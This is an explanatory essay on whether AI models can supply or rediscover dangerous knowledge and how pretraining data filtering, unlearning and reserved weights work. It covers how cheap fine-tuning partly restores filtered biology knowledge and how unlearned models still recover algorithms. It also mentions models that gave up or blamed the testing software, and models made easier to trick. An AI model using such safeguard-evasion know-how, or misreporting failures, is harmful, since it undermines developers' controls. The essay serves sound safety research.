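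Newer models still have trouble deciding what to try next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, then compared the next step they chose with the laboratory's decision. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed but hadn't applied it. A laboratory's actual decision isn't always the only good one, so the scores may understate the agents' judgment. Still, repeated trials are expensive, and someone who keeps choosing the wrong ones will run out of time or materials.

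### Whether models can replace the teacher

Critics of the third view say that it treats everything from holding a pipette to expert intuition as one barrier. Jia and colleagues instead estimate how long each skill takes to learn:

| Skill | Time |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure, recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
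| Diagnosing failures nobody has documented | Years |

These are judgments from experience rather than measurements, but they fit both sides' evidence fairly well. Active Site's beginners learned to grow cells within weeks, while Stepnogorsk's staff spent years adapting their process. The disagreement is about which of these skills an attacker would need and how many a model could supply.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that models can put into words much of what makes a technical project succeed, and that even 2024 models gave accurate guidance. But they questioned the models themselves and didn't watch beginners act on the answers. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's response to this kind of argument is that beginners can't tell good guidance from bad, which seems to have happened in the DNA task. Her objection weakens as models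 make fewer mistakes, because users then have fewer errors to catch. But it still applies because local water, equipment and supplies may differ from anything in the model's training data.

A model with video of its user could detect some of those differences. There is little evidence for this so far. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Romero-Severson and colleagues first tried a version of ChatGPT with video and sound, but volunteers found it distracting, and it repeatedly gave instructions to press red buttons on machines that had none. Those are faults of older products, and a better one could fix them. Coaching through a camera might then replace part of what the visiting team did at Stepnogorsk.

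Automated laboratories could reduce the need for hands-on skill more directly. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and run the instruments. AutoDNA has stored a digital message in DNA and read it back. People built and stocked the laboratory, fixed some breakdowns and interpreted some results, and the demonstrations didn't involve living cells or animals. The person making the request needs less skill because skilled people have already built and set up the equipment. The owners of such laboratories can therefore control who has access to them.

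### Whether filtering could withhold practical skill

Tacit knowledge that one person picks up from another is inherited knowledge, just as a published fact is. A developer can withhold it from a model only if some of it appears in the training data. Training data often includes troubleshooting advice from papers, manuals and discussion forums, and a filter could remove the advice that concerns dangerous pathogens. Basic technique is a worse target for filtering, because every biology student needs it and an attacker could learn it from videos anyway.

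Some of the traces would be hard for a filter to recognise. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, gave GPT-4o conversations in which novice and expert tutors responded to children's mistakes in mathematics. The model wrote out the steps the experts seemed to follow. Beginners who read those steps came closer to expert performance than beginners who read the experts' own account of their method. So a model can extract a skill from records of people using it, even when nobody has described it. A filter that looked only for instructions would let such records through. Tutoring happens entirely in words, though, and a laboratory notebook records much less of what its owner did by hand.

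If a practical skill was never in the training data, filtering can't remove it and the model can't pass it on. The user has to find a teacher or learn by trial and error. Removing specialised troubleshooting advice could make that practice slower and more expensive, because each failure would take longer to explain. A model connected to an automated laboratory could get around part of this by running its own trials and learning from the unfiltered results. For cyberattacks it wouldn't need a laboratory, since practising on a copy of the target software is cheap and quick.

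## Whether models can find out what no text taught them

A model may be able to work out an answer that its training text lacks. Asking a modern model to pretend that it doesn't know something is a poor test of this. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that telling a model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier doesn't reliably keep later knowledge out of its answers. Some researchers therefore train models only on old text, and others try to suppress particular knowledge in an existing model. Unsolved problems provide another test, because no text contains their solutions.

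### A model that stops at 1930

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter language model trained, as far as its developers could manage, only on text from before 1931. The training data is 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of mostly English text from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. Alan Turing's paper on computing machines appeared in 1936 and the patent for photocopying in 1942, so in principle one could test whether a model like talkie can arrive at either idea by itself.

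So far, Levine and colleagues have run a smaller test, in which they gave talkie and similar models a few short programs in Python, a language that first appeared in 1991, and asked for new ones. Each model had 100 chances at each problem. The models trained on old text did far worse than equivalent models trained on the web, though they slowly improved with scale. Their correct answers were all either one-line programs, such as adding two numbers, or small changes to the examples. In one problem, talkie saw a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write the decoder. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus.

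Levine and colleagues think this suggests that talkie understands the idea of reversing a function. It may, but a model given 100 chances could also find a one-character change by luck. The examples also supplied some of the missing knowledge, and letter-shifting codes were ancient by 1930, so talkie had to add very little.

To measure how much training on old text hurt talkie's performance, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" on web pages, using the same design and amount of computing. The two models did about equally well on basic language and number tasks, but the twin did better on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed only about half of that gap.

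Much of the rest may come from bad scans. Software transcribed the old pages, and some sentences in talkie's copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* are barely legible. In separate experiments, models trained on text from ordinary scanning software reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple cleaning of the text raised this to 70%. So a model trained on old text can fail because it learned poorly from that text, even when the text contained everything essential.

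The old text also contained later facts, because some scanned books have the wrong date and others have modern introductions or footnotes. Levine and colleagues ran a filter to catch such material, but an earlier version of talkie could still name Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws. The released model contains a little information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. If it did produce something like Turing's machine, researchers would first need to check whether Turing's paper had got past the filter.

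Training such a model to converse brings in more modern influence. Levine and colleagues used a current Claude model to judge talkie's answers during this stage, and the earlier version ended up answering in lists, like a modern chatbot. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, were stricter with their own model, TypewriterLM. They built its training answers from old documents and rejected any answer containing a word that wasn't in the source, apart from a short list of words like "the" and "this".

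### Asking for Einstein's theories

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a much harder test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Developers would train a model only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

The independent researcher Michael Hla has tried something similar with Machina Mirabilis, a model trained on text from before 1900. Zhang Jiaxin (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper article based on a feature in *Nature*, that Hla gave the model observations physicists could already make at the time, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment in which a person inside a lift can't tell gravity from acceleration. He hoped the model would work out quantum mechanics and both theories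 of relativity.

The model mostly failed, producing plausible-sounding physics in the style of its sources without connecting the phenomena. It did once answer that light breaks up into a large number of separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 explanation that light comes in packets of energy, but this led to nothing further. The answer may also have come partly from Newton's theory that light consists of particles, which nineteenth-century physicists knew. The lift is one of Einstein's main ideas, so Hla had already supplied part of what he wanted the model to discover.

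Hassabis's date raises the same difficulty, because the test would withhold only the last part of Einstein's work. By 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and the idea behind his lift thought experiment, and Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into a single geometry. A model would still have to describe gravity as the curvature of space-time and find the right equations, which took Einstein four more years. A model trained only on English text would have a harder job, since most of these papers were in German.

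Zahavy, the DeepMind researcher behind *LLMs can't jump*, expects language models to fail at the most important part of discovery, which is abduction, or inventing an explanation for something surprising. He distinguishes this from deduction, which applies a known rule to a case, and induction, which finds a rule in many cases. He says language models are good at induction and rapidly getting good at deduction, so one that started from Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of his theory. But he calls them "structurally incapable" of coming up with those assumptions themselves.

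General relativity is a good example for Zahavy's argument because the data offered so little help. Newton's theory had one known failure, a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers explained that with an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. Einstein reached his starting assumptions by imagining physical situations. Zahavy proposes giving AI systems consistent simulations of the physical world to play a similar role.

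A study by Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues lends him some support. As Zhang Jiaxin describes it, they gave an AI model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something from them but came up with a different law for each system, all of them wrong. A model can evidently find patterns in orbits without finding the rule that produces them.

This is evidence that such leaps are hard, but Zahavy claims more than that. He argues from one discovery by one exceptional physicist, and most human scientists don't make leaps like that either. His argument doesn't show that a language model could never propose the right assumptions, and Hla's model did occasionally propose something interesting.

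Nobody should read much into that model's failures, though, because it was a very weak reasoner. Luo and colleagues gave several models school science questions, most with four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%:

| Model | Training text | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's GPT-1900 | before 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
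| talkie | before 1931 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | web, up to 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Some of these questions assume modern knowledge, which puts the older models at a disadvantage. Even so, the model Hla tested on quantum mechanics did no better than guessing on the harder school questions. TypewriterLM, whose training data ends close to Hassabis's proposed cutoff, did little better.

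Larger models trained on old text would make a fairer test. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues said they were training one at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and hoped to release it that summer. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still described talkie as one of the largest of its kind. Levine and colleagues estimate they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would be much better than talkie but still years behind the models that now prove theorems.

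Others have tried to design better tests. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose that a committee of experts choose a historical breakthrough without telling the developers in advance, then supply a carefully checked collection of everything known before it. Keeping the choice secret would stop developers from steering a model towards the answer, as Hla may have done with the lift. *can an ai scientist really discover knowledge*, from the British research agency ARIA, describes a system called Albert that uses virtual instruments to explore simple worlds with invented laws of physics, biology and chemistry. Those laws apply nowhere else, so a model can't have learned them from old books.

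### Reinventing famous algorithms

Models trained on old text lack all later knowledge. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposed removing a single result instead, by making a model forget it and then testing whether the model could derive it again. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, using 20 well-known algorithms, which are step-by-step procedures for solving a problem. These included Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others and Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network.

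Zhao and colleagues used three open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. For each algorithm, they trained a copy of the model to stop revealing it, then gave that copy programming problems that required it. In one prompt, they asked the model to invent a shortest-route method and specified how fast the method had to be. The model could write and run Python code, and its final program had to pass every test within a time limit. If it failed, another copy of the same model tried to diagnose the mistake before the next attempt. For each algorithm, they ran 128 trials without hints, 128 with a general hint about the approach, and 128 with the steps explained in words.

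| Model | | No hint | General hint | Steps explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Trials that succeeded | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| | Algorithms recovered at least once | 10 of 20 | 13 | 20 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Trials that succeeded | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| | Algorithms recovered at least once | 6 of 20 | 9 | 16 |
| Gemma-4-12B | Trials that succeeded | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |
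| | Algorithms recovered at least once | 11 of 20 | 14 | 20 |

Without hints, 9 of the 20 algorithms were never recovered by any of the three models. The Qwen Thinking and Gemma models could solve almost all of them before the unlearning, so the problems weren't simply too hard to program. Zhao and colleagues also compared the algorithms by their difficulty ratings on a programming website. Of the 12 in the lower range, 11 were recovered by at least one model, but no model recovered any of the 6 in the upper range.

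Some short algorithms were hard to find too. Moore's voting algorithm finds the item that makes up more than half of a list. It goes through the list once, storing one candidate and a count that rises when the next item matches and falls when it doesn't. The algorithm is easy to understand, but no model found it without a hint.

Given a general hint, at least one model recovered five of the nine algorithms, though usually in only a small share of trials. When the steps were explained, models produced every algorithm at least once. Following explained steps is not discovery, but it shows that the models could still write the programs and had mostly lacked the idea.

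Feedback helped the models persist. Without a diagnosis after each failure, their attempts got shorter, and some gave up or blamed the testing software. A diagnosis from another copy of the Qwen Thinking model raised its success rate from 20.5% to 30.1%, and one from a stronger model raised it to 36.6%. But the model recovered 10 of the 20 algorithms in all three cases, so better diagnoses made it succeed more often on algorithms it could already recover and didn't help it recover new ones.

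Zhao and colleagues also ran a much simpler test, in which they left the weights alone and prevented the models from writing an algorithm's name, or parts of it, while they worked. Across four models, two of them with around 30 billion parameters, this lowered the average success rate by 23.2 percentage points. The models still had all the knowledge but had apparently relied on the name to recall it. They did much worse with some of the more obscure algorithms and about as well as before with simple ones like Euclid's.

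That result shows that these models depend heavily on memory, even on problems where they appear to be reasoning. It also shows that making knowledge harder to recall can look much like removing it. The share of algorithms that the models solved at least once fell only from 98.8% to 92.5%, so someone willing to retry could still have obtained nearly all of them.

### Leftover knowledge and lost ability

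Knowledge left over after unlearning makes models in the algorithm study look better at rediscovery than they are, while damage from the unlearning makes them look worse.

Dijkstra's algorithm is probably an example of the first. After the unlearning, Gemma recovered it in 88.3% of trials without a hint, but it was also one of the algorithms that the unlearning removed least thoroughly from the models. Roughly a quarter of Gemma's answers to Zhao and colleagues' test questions still contained something about it. Even a perfect result on such questions doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. The Qwen Thinking model's answers contained nothing about Kadane's algorithm, which finds the stretch of a list with the largest sum, yet the model then recovered it in 96.1% of trials. It may have rediscovered an easy idea, or the unlearning may never have removed it.

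The opposite error is also possible, because unlearning can make a model so much worse at mathematics that it fails to reinvent an algorithm for reasons unrelated to the missing idea. Gemma's score on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 82.2% to 53.3% after it forgot the Hungarian algorithm, which assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. In another case its score fell to 45.6%. The unlearning also rewarded the models for not revealing the algorithm, and this effect may have partly carried over to the programming problems. Zhao and colleagues tried to limit this by keeping such problems out of the unlearning data.

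General damage can't explain everything, though. After forgetting Strassen's method for multiplying matrices, the Qwen Thinking model scored almost exactly the same in mathematics and only somewhat worse in programming. Yet it never recovered the method without having the steps explained.

Zhao and colleagues treat the success rate after unlearning as roughly an upper bound on what the models could invent, which would be right if leftover knowledge were the only source of error. But unlearning also damages the models, which lowers their success rate, so the true figure could be higher or lower. A small number of trials can also miss rare successes. If a model had a 1% chance of finding an algorithm in each of 128 independent trials, it would fail in all of them about 28% of the time. "Never recovered" therefore means that success was rare for these models, but they might still succeed given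 thousands of trials.

Training a new model on text that omits the algorithm would be the clean solution, but Zhao and colleagues rejected this as far too expensive. Such a model would still get help from the prompts, which stated that a fast enough method existed. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment similarly knew that a bomb was possible.

### Facts that no single text states

A model can also recover a missing idea during training, by combining examples as it learns from them, before anyone asks it to reason about the idea. In the experiment by Treutlein and colleagues, GPT-3.5 worked out from thousands of distances which city a code name stood for. The same researchers trained models on the results of individual coin flips. Afterwards, a model could often report whether a coin was biased, though no training example had mentioned bias.

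Betley and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. They fine-tuned a model on 90 personal details that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a love of Wagner's music. Each was harmless, and none named him. The model then answered other questions as Hitler.

Like the city experiment, this one only required the model to connect hints to something it already knew. In the coin experiment, the model came a little closer to learning a new fact, but a coin's bias is just a summary of its flips. None of these experiments shows that a model can assemble a missing scientific theory from scattered remarks.

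### What frontier models found in 2026

In 2026, models much stronger than talkie and the unlearned models solved problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. The weaker models' results alone would suggest that language models rarely discover anything they haven't read. In May, according to Zhang Jiaxin, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced small new abstractions instead of just searching through possibilities. He also noted that it had combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

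A more famous result followed in November. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guided the company's model, Claude. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he recalls that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". VentureBeat points out that human researchers still choose the problems and supply the first strategies, so the proof was a collaboration, but neither Alpöge nor Claude had learned it from a text.

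OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication makes an especially useful comparison with the algorithm study. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two of them the usual way takes eight times as much work whenever their width doubles. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes only seven times as much, and later researchers gradually improved on it. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (2026) explains that OpenAI's models have now settled how far this can go. For very large matrices, doubling the width multiplies the work by about 4.8, and no method can do better. In mathematical terms:

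work ∝ n^2.25, where n is the width of the matrices

Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so the model wasn't repeating the prevailing opinion.

Strassen's method is also one of the nine that the small models never recovered without hints. They had to start without knowing it. A frontier model went far beyond it, but that model had been able to learn the method and more than 50 years of work that built on it.

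The third result directly concerns one of the dangerous capabilities, breaking encryption. Many newer encryption systems rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, because some problems about them seem hard even for quantum computers. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) describes four papers reporting results that an internal Claude model found about lattices. Three support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth gives a quantum algorithm for certain lattices with extra structure, and the algorithm's running time grows much more slowly than cryptographers would want.

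The attack doesn't break the American encryption standards based on lattices, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), though the group expects the attack to improve. A developer who wanted to prevent such a discovery could remove the published research on lattices from the training data, but much of that research uses mathematics that has many other applications.

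These results also count against the broadest version of Zahavy's argument. To find a faster algorithm or a proof, a model has to come up with something to try, which the rules of logic don't supply, so "structurally incapable" no longer describes models in mathematics. His view remains untested in physics, the field he was writing about, where a new theory may also require new concepts.

### Weak models without the knowledge, strong models with it

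The studies of old text and unlearning used models that lacked the relevant knowledge but also couldn't reason very well. The models behind the 2026 discoveries reasoned extremely well and had nearly everything people had written on the subject. Because the two groups differ in both knowledge and reasoning, comparing them can't show which of the two explains the different results.

| | Relevant knowledge withheld | Nearly all of it available |
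|---|---|---|
| **Small models** | Zhao and colleagues' models never recovered 9 of 20 algorithms without hints; talkie wrote one-line programs | Before unlearning, two of the three models solved almost all 20 |
| **Frontier models** | None of these studies tested this | Riemann hypothesis, matrix multiplication, lattice attack |

The empty combination is the one that matters for withholding dangerous knowledge. For example, a developer wants to know what a very capable model would do without knowledge of virology, and neither talkie nor the Riemann proof shows that.

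In one respect, an unsolved problem is harder than any gap a filter could leave in the training data. Nobody knows the answer, so no hint of it can have leaked into the data, and there may not be one. If frontier models can add a missing step under those conditions, they could probably rediscover a single deleted theorem when all the closely related results are still in the data.

However, a filter can remove much more than one step, including a subject's basic facts, methods, standard examples and record of what failed. A model working at the edge of mathematics has a complete foundation and builds a little further, while a model trained without virology would have to rebuild the foundation first. The small models' results suggest that reasoning is least effective at this rebuilding, but they can't show how much a stronger reasoner would improve on them.

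Researchers can sometimes test a frontier model this way without training a new one. Every model's training data ends on some date, so it lacks results published afterwards. Researchers could ask a strong model to reproduce such results without web access. Most of these gaps would be narrow, though, so researchers would learn more about the effect of missing single facts than about the effect of missing a whole subject.

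### Why cheap checking matters

The discoveries of 2026 also came from fields where answers are unusually easy to check. The first version of the Riemann proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of an argument. Alpöge released it on 20 November, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Confirming general relativity took much longer. Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, and astronomers first confirmed its prediction about starlight bending near the sun in May 1919, during an eclipse.

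When ideas are easy to check, a model can succeed by trying thousands and keeping the few that work. Developers can use the same checks in training, as DeepSeek-AI did when it rewarded correct answers in mathematics. Models therefore get the most practice in subjects where their mistakes are easiest to find.

The Greek news site Newpost reports in *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στη φυσική* (2026) that AI now solves difficult problems in physics, but that its theories still need experiments to confirm them. In its list of November's achievements, VentureBeat describes a proposed way of combining gravity with quantum theory as a "candidate framework", but describes the Riemann result as a proof.

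Virology depends on experiments too, so the lattice result is a much better guide to what models might discover about encryption than to what they might rediscover about pathogens.

Checking has limits even where it is easy. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the extra feedback didn't lead the Qwen model to a single new algorithm. A check can only pick out a good idea once the model, or a search like AlphaGo Zero's, has produced it.

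### Where skill at finding software flaws comes from

Cyberattacks are easy to test, and they can draw on a huge amount of inherited knowledge, including decades of public reports about earlier flaws and the code that fixed them. If models learn to carry out attacks mainly from security writing, a developer could weaken that skill by leaving the writing out of the training data, but this would achieve less if the skill comes with the ability to program.

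OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as the first model it had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic, by contrast, said in April that it had not explicitly trained Claude Mythos Preview to find and exploit flaws, and that the ability had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, so nobody could have taught it that particular flaw.

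Anthropic's statement supports the view that the skill comes with general ability. There is good reason to expect this, because a programmer who can follow exactly what code does, including in cases its author didn't think of, needs little more to find its flaws. Users pay for the same understanding when they ask a model to fix their software.

But the statement covers only what Anthropic deliberately trained the model to do, not how much the model picked up in pretraining, where it probably read many descriptions of earlier flaws and how people exploited them. Anthropic had also worked on the skill before. *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes a small team that set out to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and fixing flaws, while avoiding work that clearly favoured attackers. Some of what that team learned may have carried over to later models.

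To separate these influences, researchers could train two equally good programming models, one of them without security writing, and give both the same unfamiliar software to examine. The model trained without security writing would probably still find many flaws that show up as crashes or wrong results. It might have more trouble seeing that a harmless-looking fault could give an attacker control, since people took years to discover some of the techniques for exploiting such faults.

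## Keeping knowledge out of the training data

Several teams have compared filtered and unfiltered models in this way, mostly filtering out biology or medicine. Some then fine-tuned the filtered model on the withheld material to see how quickly it caught up.

### How a filtering pipeline works

A pretraining dataset can contain hundreds of millions of documents. People can't read them all, and running a good AI classifier on every one would take a lot of computing power. Developers therefore start with a cheap test and save the better one for documents that the cheap test flags. The *Deep Ignorance* team built its pipeline this way:

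1. The team started with 24,453 scientific papers on subjects close to biological weapons. The papers came with WMDP, a multiple-choice test that researchers use as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.
2. An AI model picked out key terms from these papers to make a list of blocked terms, and a program searched the training data for them. About 92% of documents passed this test and stayed in the dataset without further checks.
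3. A classifier estimated how likely each flagged document was to be hazardous. This was a small model that the team had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. The team removed every document that scored above a chosen threshold.
4. To make up for the missing text, the team repeated some of what was left, so that all its models trained on 550 billion tokens.
5. The team trained a new model from scratch, so its weights never held anything from the removed documents.

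The classifier is there because blocked terms also appear in harmless writing. A page about food hygiene, for example, could easily contain "pathogen" and another blocked term. A developer who wants a stricter filter can skip the classifier and remove everything the list flags.

Building and running the whole filtering pipeline added only about 0.8% to the computing needed to train a model. Mistakes are hard to fix, though, because a developer who later finds that the filter missed something has to train the model again or fall back on unlearning.

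### Missed documents and wrongly removed ones

A filter can miss hazardous documents or remove harmless ones, and reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter removes. Precision is the share of removed documents that were hazardous. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier has a recall of 98% but a precision of only 44%.

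A hypothetical dataset has a million documents, 10,000 of them hazardous. At 98% recall, the filter catches 9,800 of the hazardous ones. If these make up 44% of everything it removes, it removes about 22,300 documents, of which about 12,500 are harmless. The table compares this strict filter with a hypothetical one that has a higher threshold.

| | Strict filter | Lenient filter |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98% | 80% |
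| Precision | 44% | 80% |
| Hazardous documents missed | 200 | 2,000 |
| Harmless documents removed | about 12,500 | 2,000 |
| Hazardous share of the remaining data | 0.02% | 0.2% |

The filter removes only 12,500 of the 990,000 harmless documents, but filters make most of these mistakes in subjects close to the hazardous ones, so the loss falls mainly on people who want help with ordinary biology. The filter also misses 200 hazardous documents, and at the same rate it would miss 100,000 in a dataset of 500 million.

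Models differ in whether they can learn from that amount. Zhang and colleagues' small arithmetic models could build on 1% exposure but not on 0.1%, which would make even the lenient filter look fairly safe. But larger models learn more from each example, and Shilov and colleagues worry that a small amount of mislabelled text could be enough to teach such models.

### What filtering did in Deep Ignorance

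*Deep Ignorance* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in a main stage, then on 50 billion in a final stage with more scientific and instructional text. For one filtered model, it used only the list of blocked terms in both stages. For another, it used the list in the main stage and added the classifier in the final stage.

The team also had to change the test, because someone who always chose the longest answer would score 46% on the original WMDP biology questions. They dropped every question that three other AI models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, the model never saw the options side by side, and the researchers compared the probability it assigned to each answer. Random guessing scores about 25% on either version.

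| | Unfiltered | List, then classifier in the final stage | List only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed, main stage | none | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Documents removed, final stage | none | 5.0% | 9.4% |
| WMDP biology, options together | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| WMDP biology, options apart | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| MMLU, a broad academic exam | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

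Filtering removed nearly all of the model's advantage over guessing when it saw the answer options separately, but only about half when it saw them together. A model that knows some general biology can often rule out a wrong answer when it sees all four, so the higher score may reflect elimination more than hazardous knowledge that got past the filter. Either way, the model is some help to a person choosing between options.

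Filtering did little harm to general ability. The list-only model lost 1.7 points on MMLU, and the model with the classifier lost almost nothing. The classifier model's higher average score comes almost entirely from one test, guessing the last word of a passage, so it isn't good evidence that filtering makes models smarter.

The team then fine-tuned the models on the 24,453 papers for 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights) and 305 million tokens. The filtered models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, had generally failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, as a company might do for unrelated reasons, didn't bring back any of the filtered knowledge.

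Running ten thousand steps takes little work. A later study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), estimates that one such run would cost about $50. *Deep Ignorance* notes that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. It predicts that the shortage of good material will be a bigger obstacle, since making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. That sum includes writing the exam questions, so it overstates the cost of the documents alone.

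Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for changing behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a model can pick up rudeness from almost anywhere, while precise scientific facts appear in only a small share of documents. This fits the idea that some dangerous abilities depend on a particular body of knowledge, but it also means filtering is a poor way to change what a model is willing to do.

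### Anthropic's smaller effect

Anthropic's experiment covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models from scratch, and drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples. At a medium model size, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Because guessing scores 25%, they describe this as a reduction of a third:

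(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 33%

Scores in general knowledge, coding and prose didn't drop significantly. But the unfiltered model scored less than nine points better than guessing on hazardous knowledge, so it had little to lose. The experiment shows that a filter can reduce the targeted knowledge without much harm to other abilities, but not what would happen to a model with extensive knowledge of the subject.

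Chen and colleagues' most useful finding may be about how to choose a filter. They built several classifiers and scored each by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. A large Claude model following written instructions about what counts as harmful scored highest, at 0.96. A much smaller model they fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so they tried it as a second check after the small one. The AI trained on that data scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data.

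This is likely because the researchers had tested their classifiers on answers that Claude had written to harmless or harmful exam questions, and real web pages are much messier. A classifier with an excellent test score may therefore work poorly on actual training data, and a developer may find this out only after training a model on the filtered data.

### Filtering words instead of documents

An otherwise harmless document can also contain hazardous material. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English web pages and found that it had learned some basic French, apparently from short quotations in English text. A filter that works on whole documents has to remove the entire page or leave the French in.

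Rathi and Radford avoid this choice by labelling individual tokens. In one version of their method, the model can see medical words while it trains but doesn't learn to predict them. In another, a placeholder replaces those words, so the model never sees them. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the model's ability in biology less than filtering documents did.

Their best-known result is about scale. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and expressed each filtered model's lag in medicine as a slowdown:

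slowdown = computing used for the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs to match it

Token filtering produced the 7,000-fold gap in the largest model. Document filtering slowed a model of that size only about 30-fold. Both figures grew with model size. When the largest models wrote free-form answers to common medical questions, a Claude model rated the answers from the token-filtered model about ten times less correct than those from the unfiltered model. Document filtering reduced correctness less.

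An attacker could fine-tune the filtered model to restore the lost ability with far less compute than a slowdown of 7,000 suggests. The model has still learned language, biology and everything else in the dataset, and the attacker can build on all of it.

Token filtering also needs a label for every word, and these are harder to get right than labels for whole pages. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier could work if they lowered its threshold, so that it removed more harmless text along with the medical text, and then trained for longer. That may be a real sacrifice for a developer already short of good data.

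### Confining knowledge to weights a developer can delete

Another approach accepts that the labels will be wrong. Shilov and colleagues, most of them connected to Anthropic, reserve a small part of the model for the unwanted subject and delete it after training. During training, they treat text differently depending on its label:

- Text labelled as hazardous changes only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as harmless passes through the model with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
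- Text with no clear label changes all the weights.

An unlabelled hazardous document can change any part of the model, but in practice it mostly changes the reserved weights, because these already handle similar text. This approach can therefore tolerate labelling mistakes that would undermine a filter.

Shilov and colleagues tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. Ordinary filtering lost much of its effect once a few Spanish stories got through unlabelled. As the number of missed stories grew, the model with reserved weights got better at Spanish much more slowly than the filtered model, but it was somewhat worse at English. In a more realistic test, which removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the method needed about 6% more computing to reach the same general ability.

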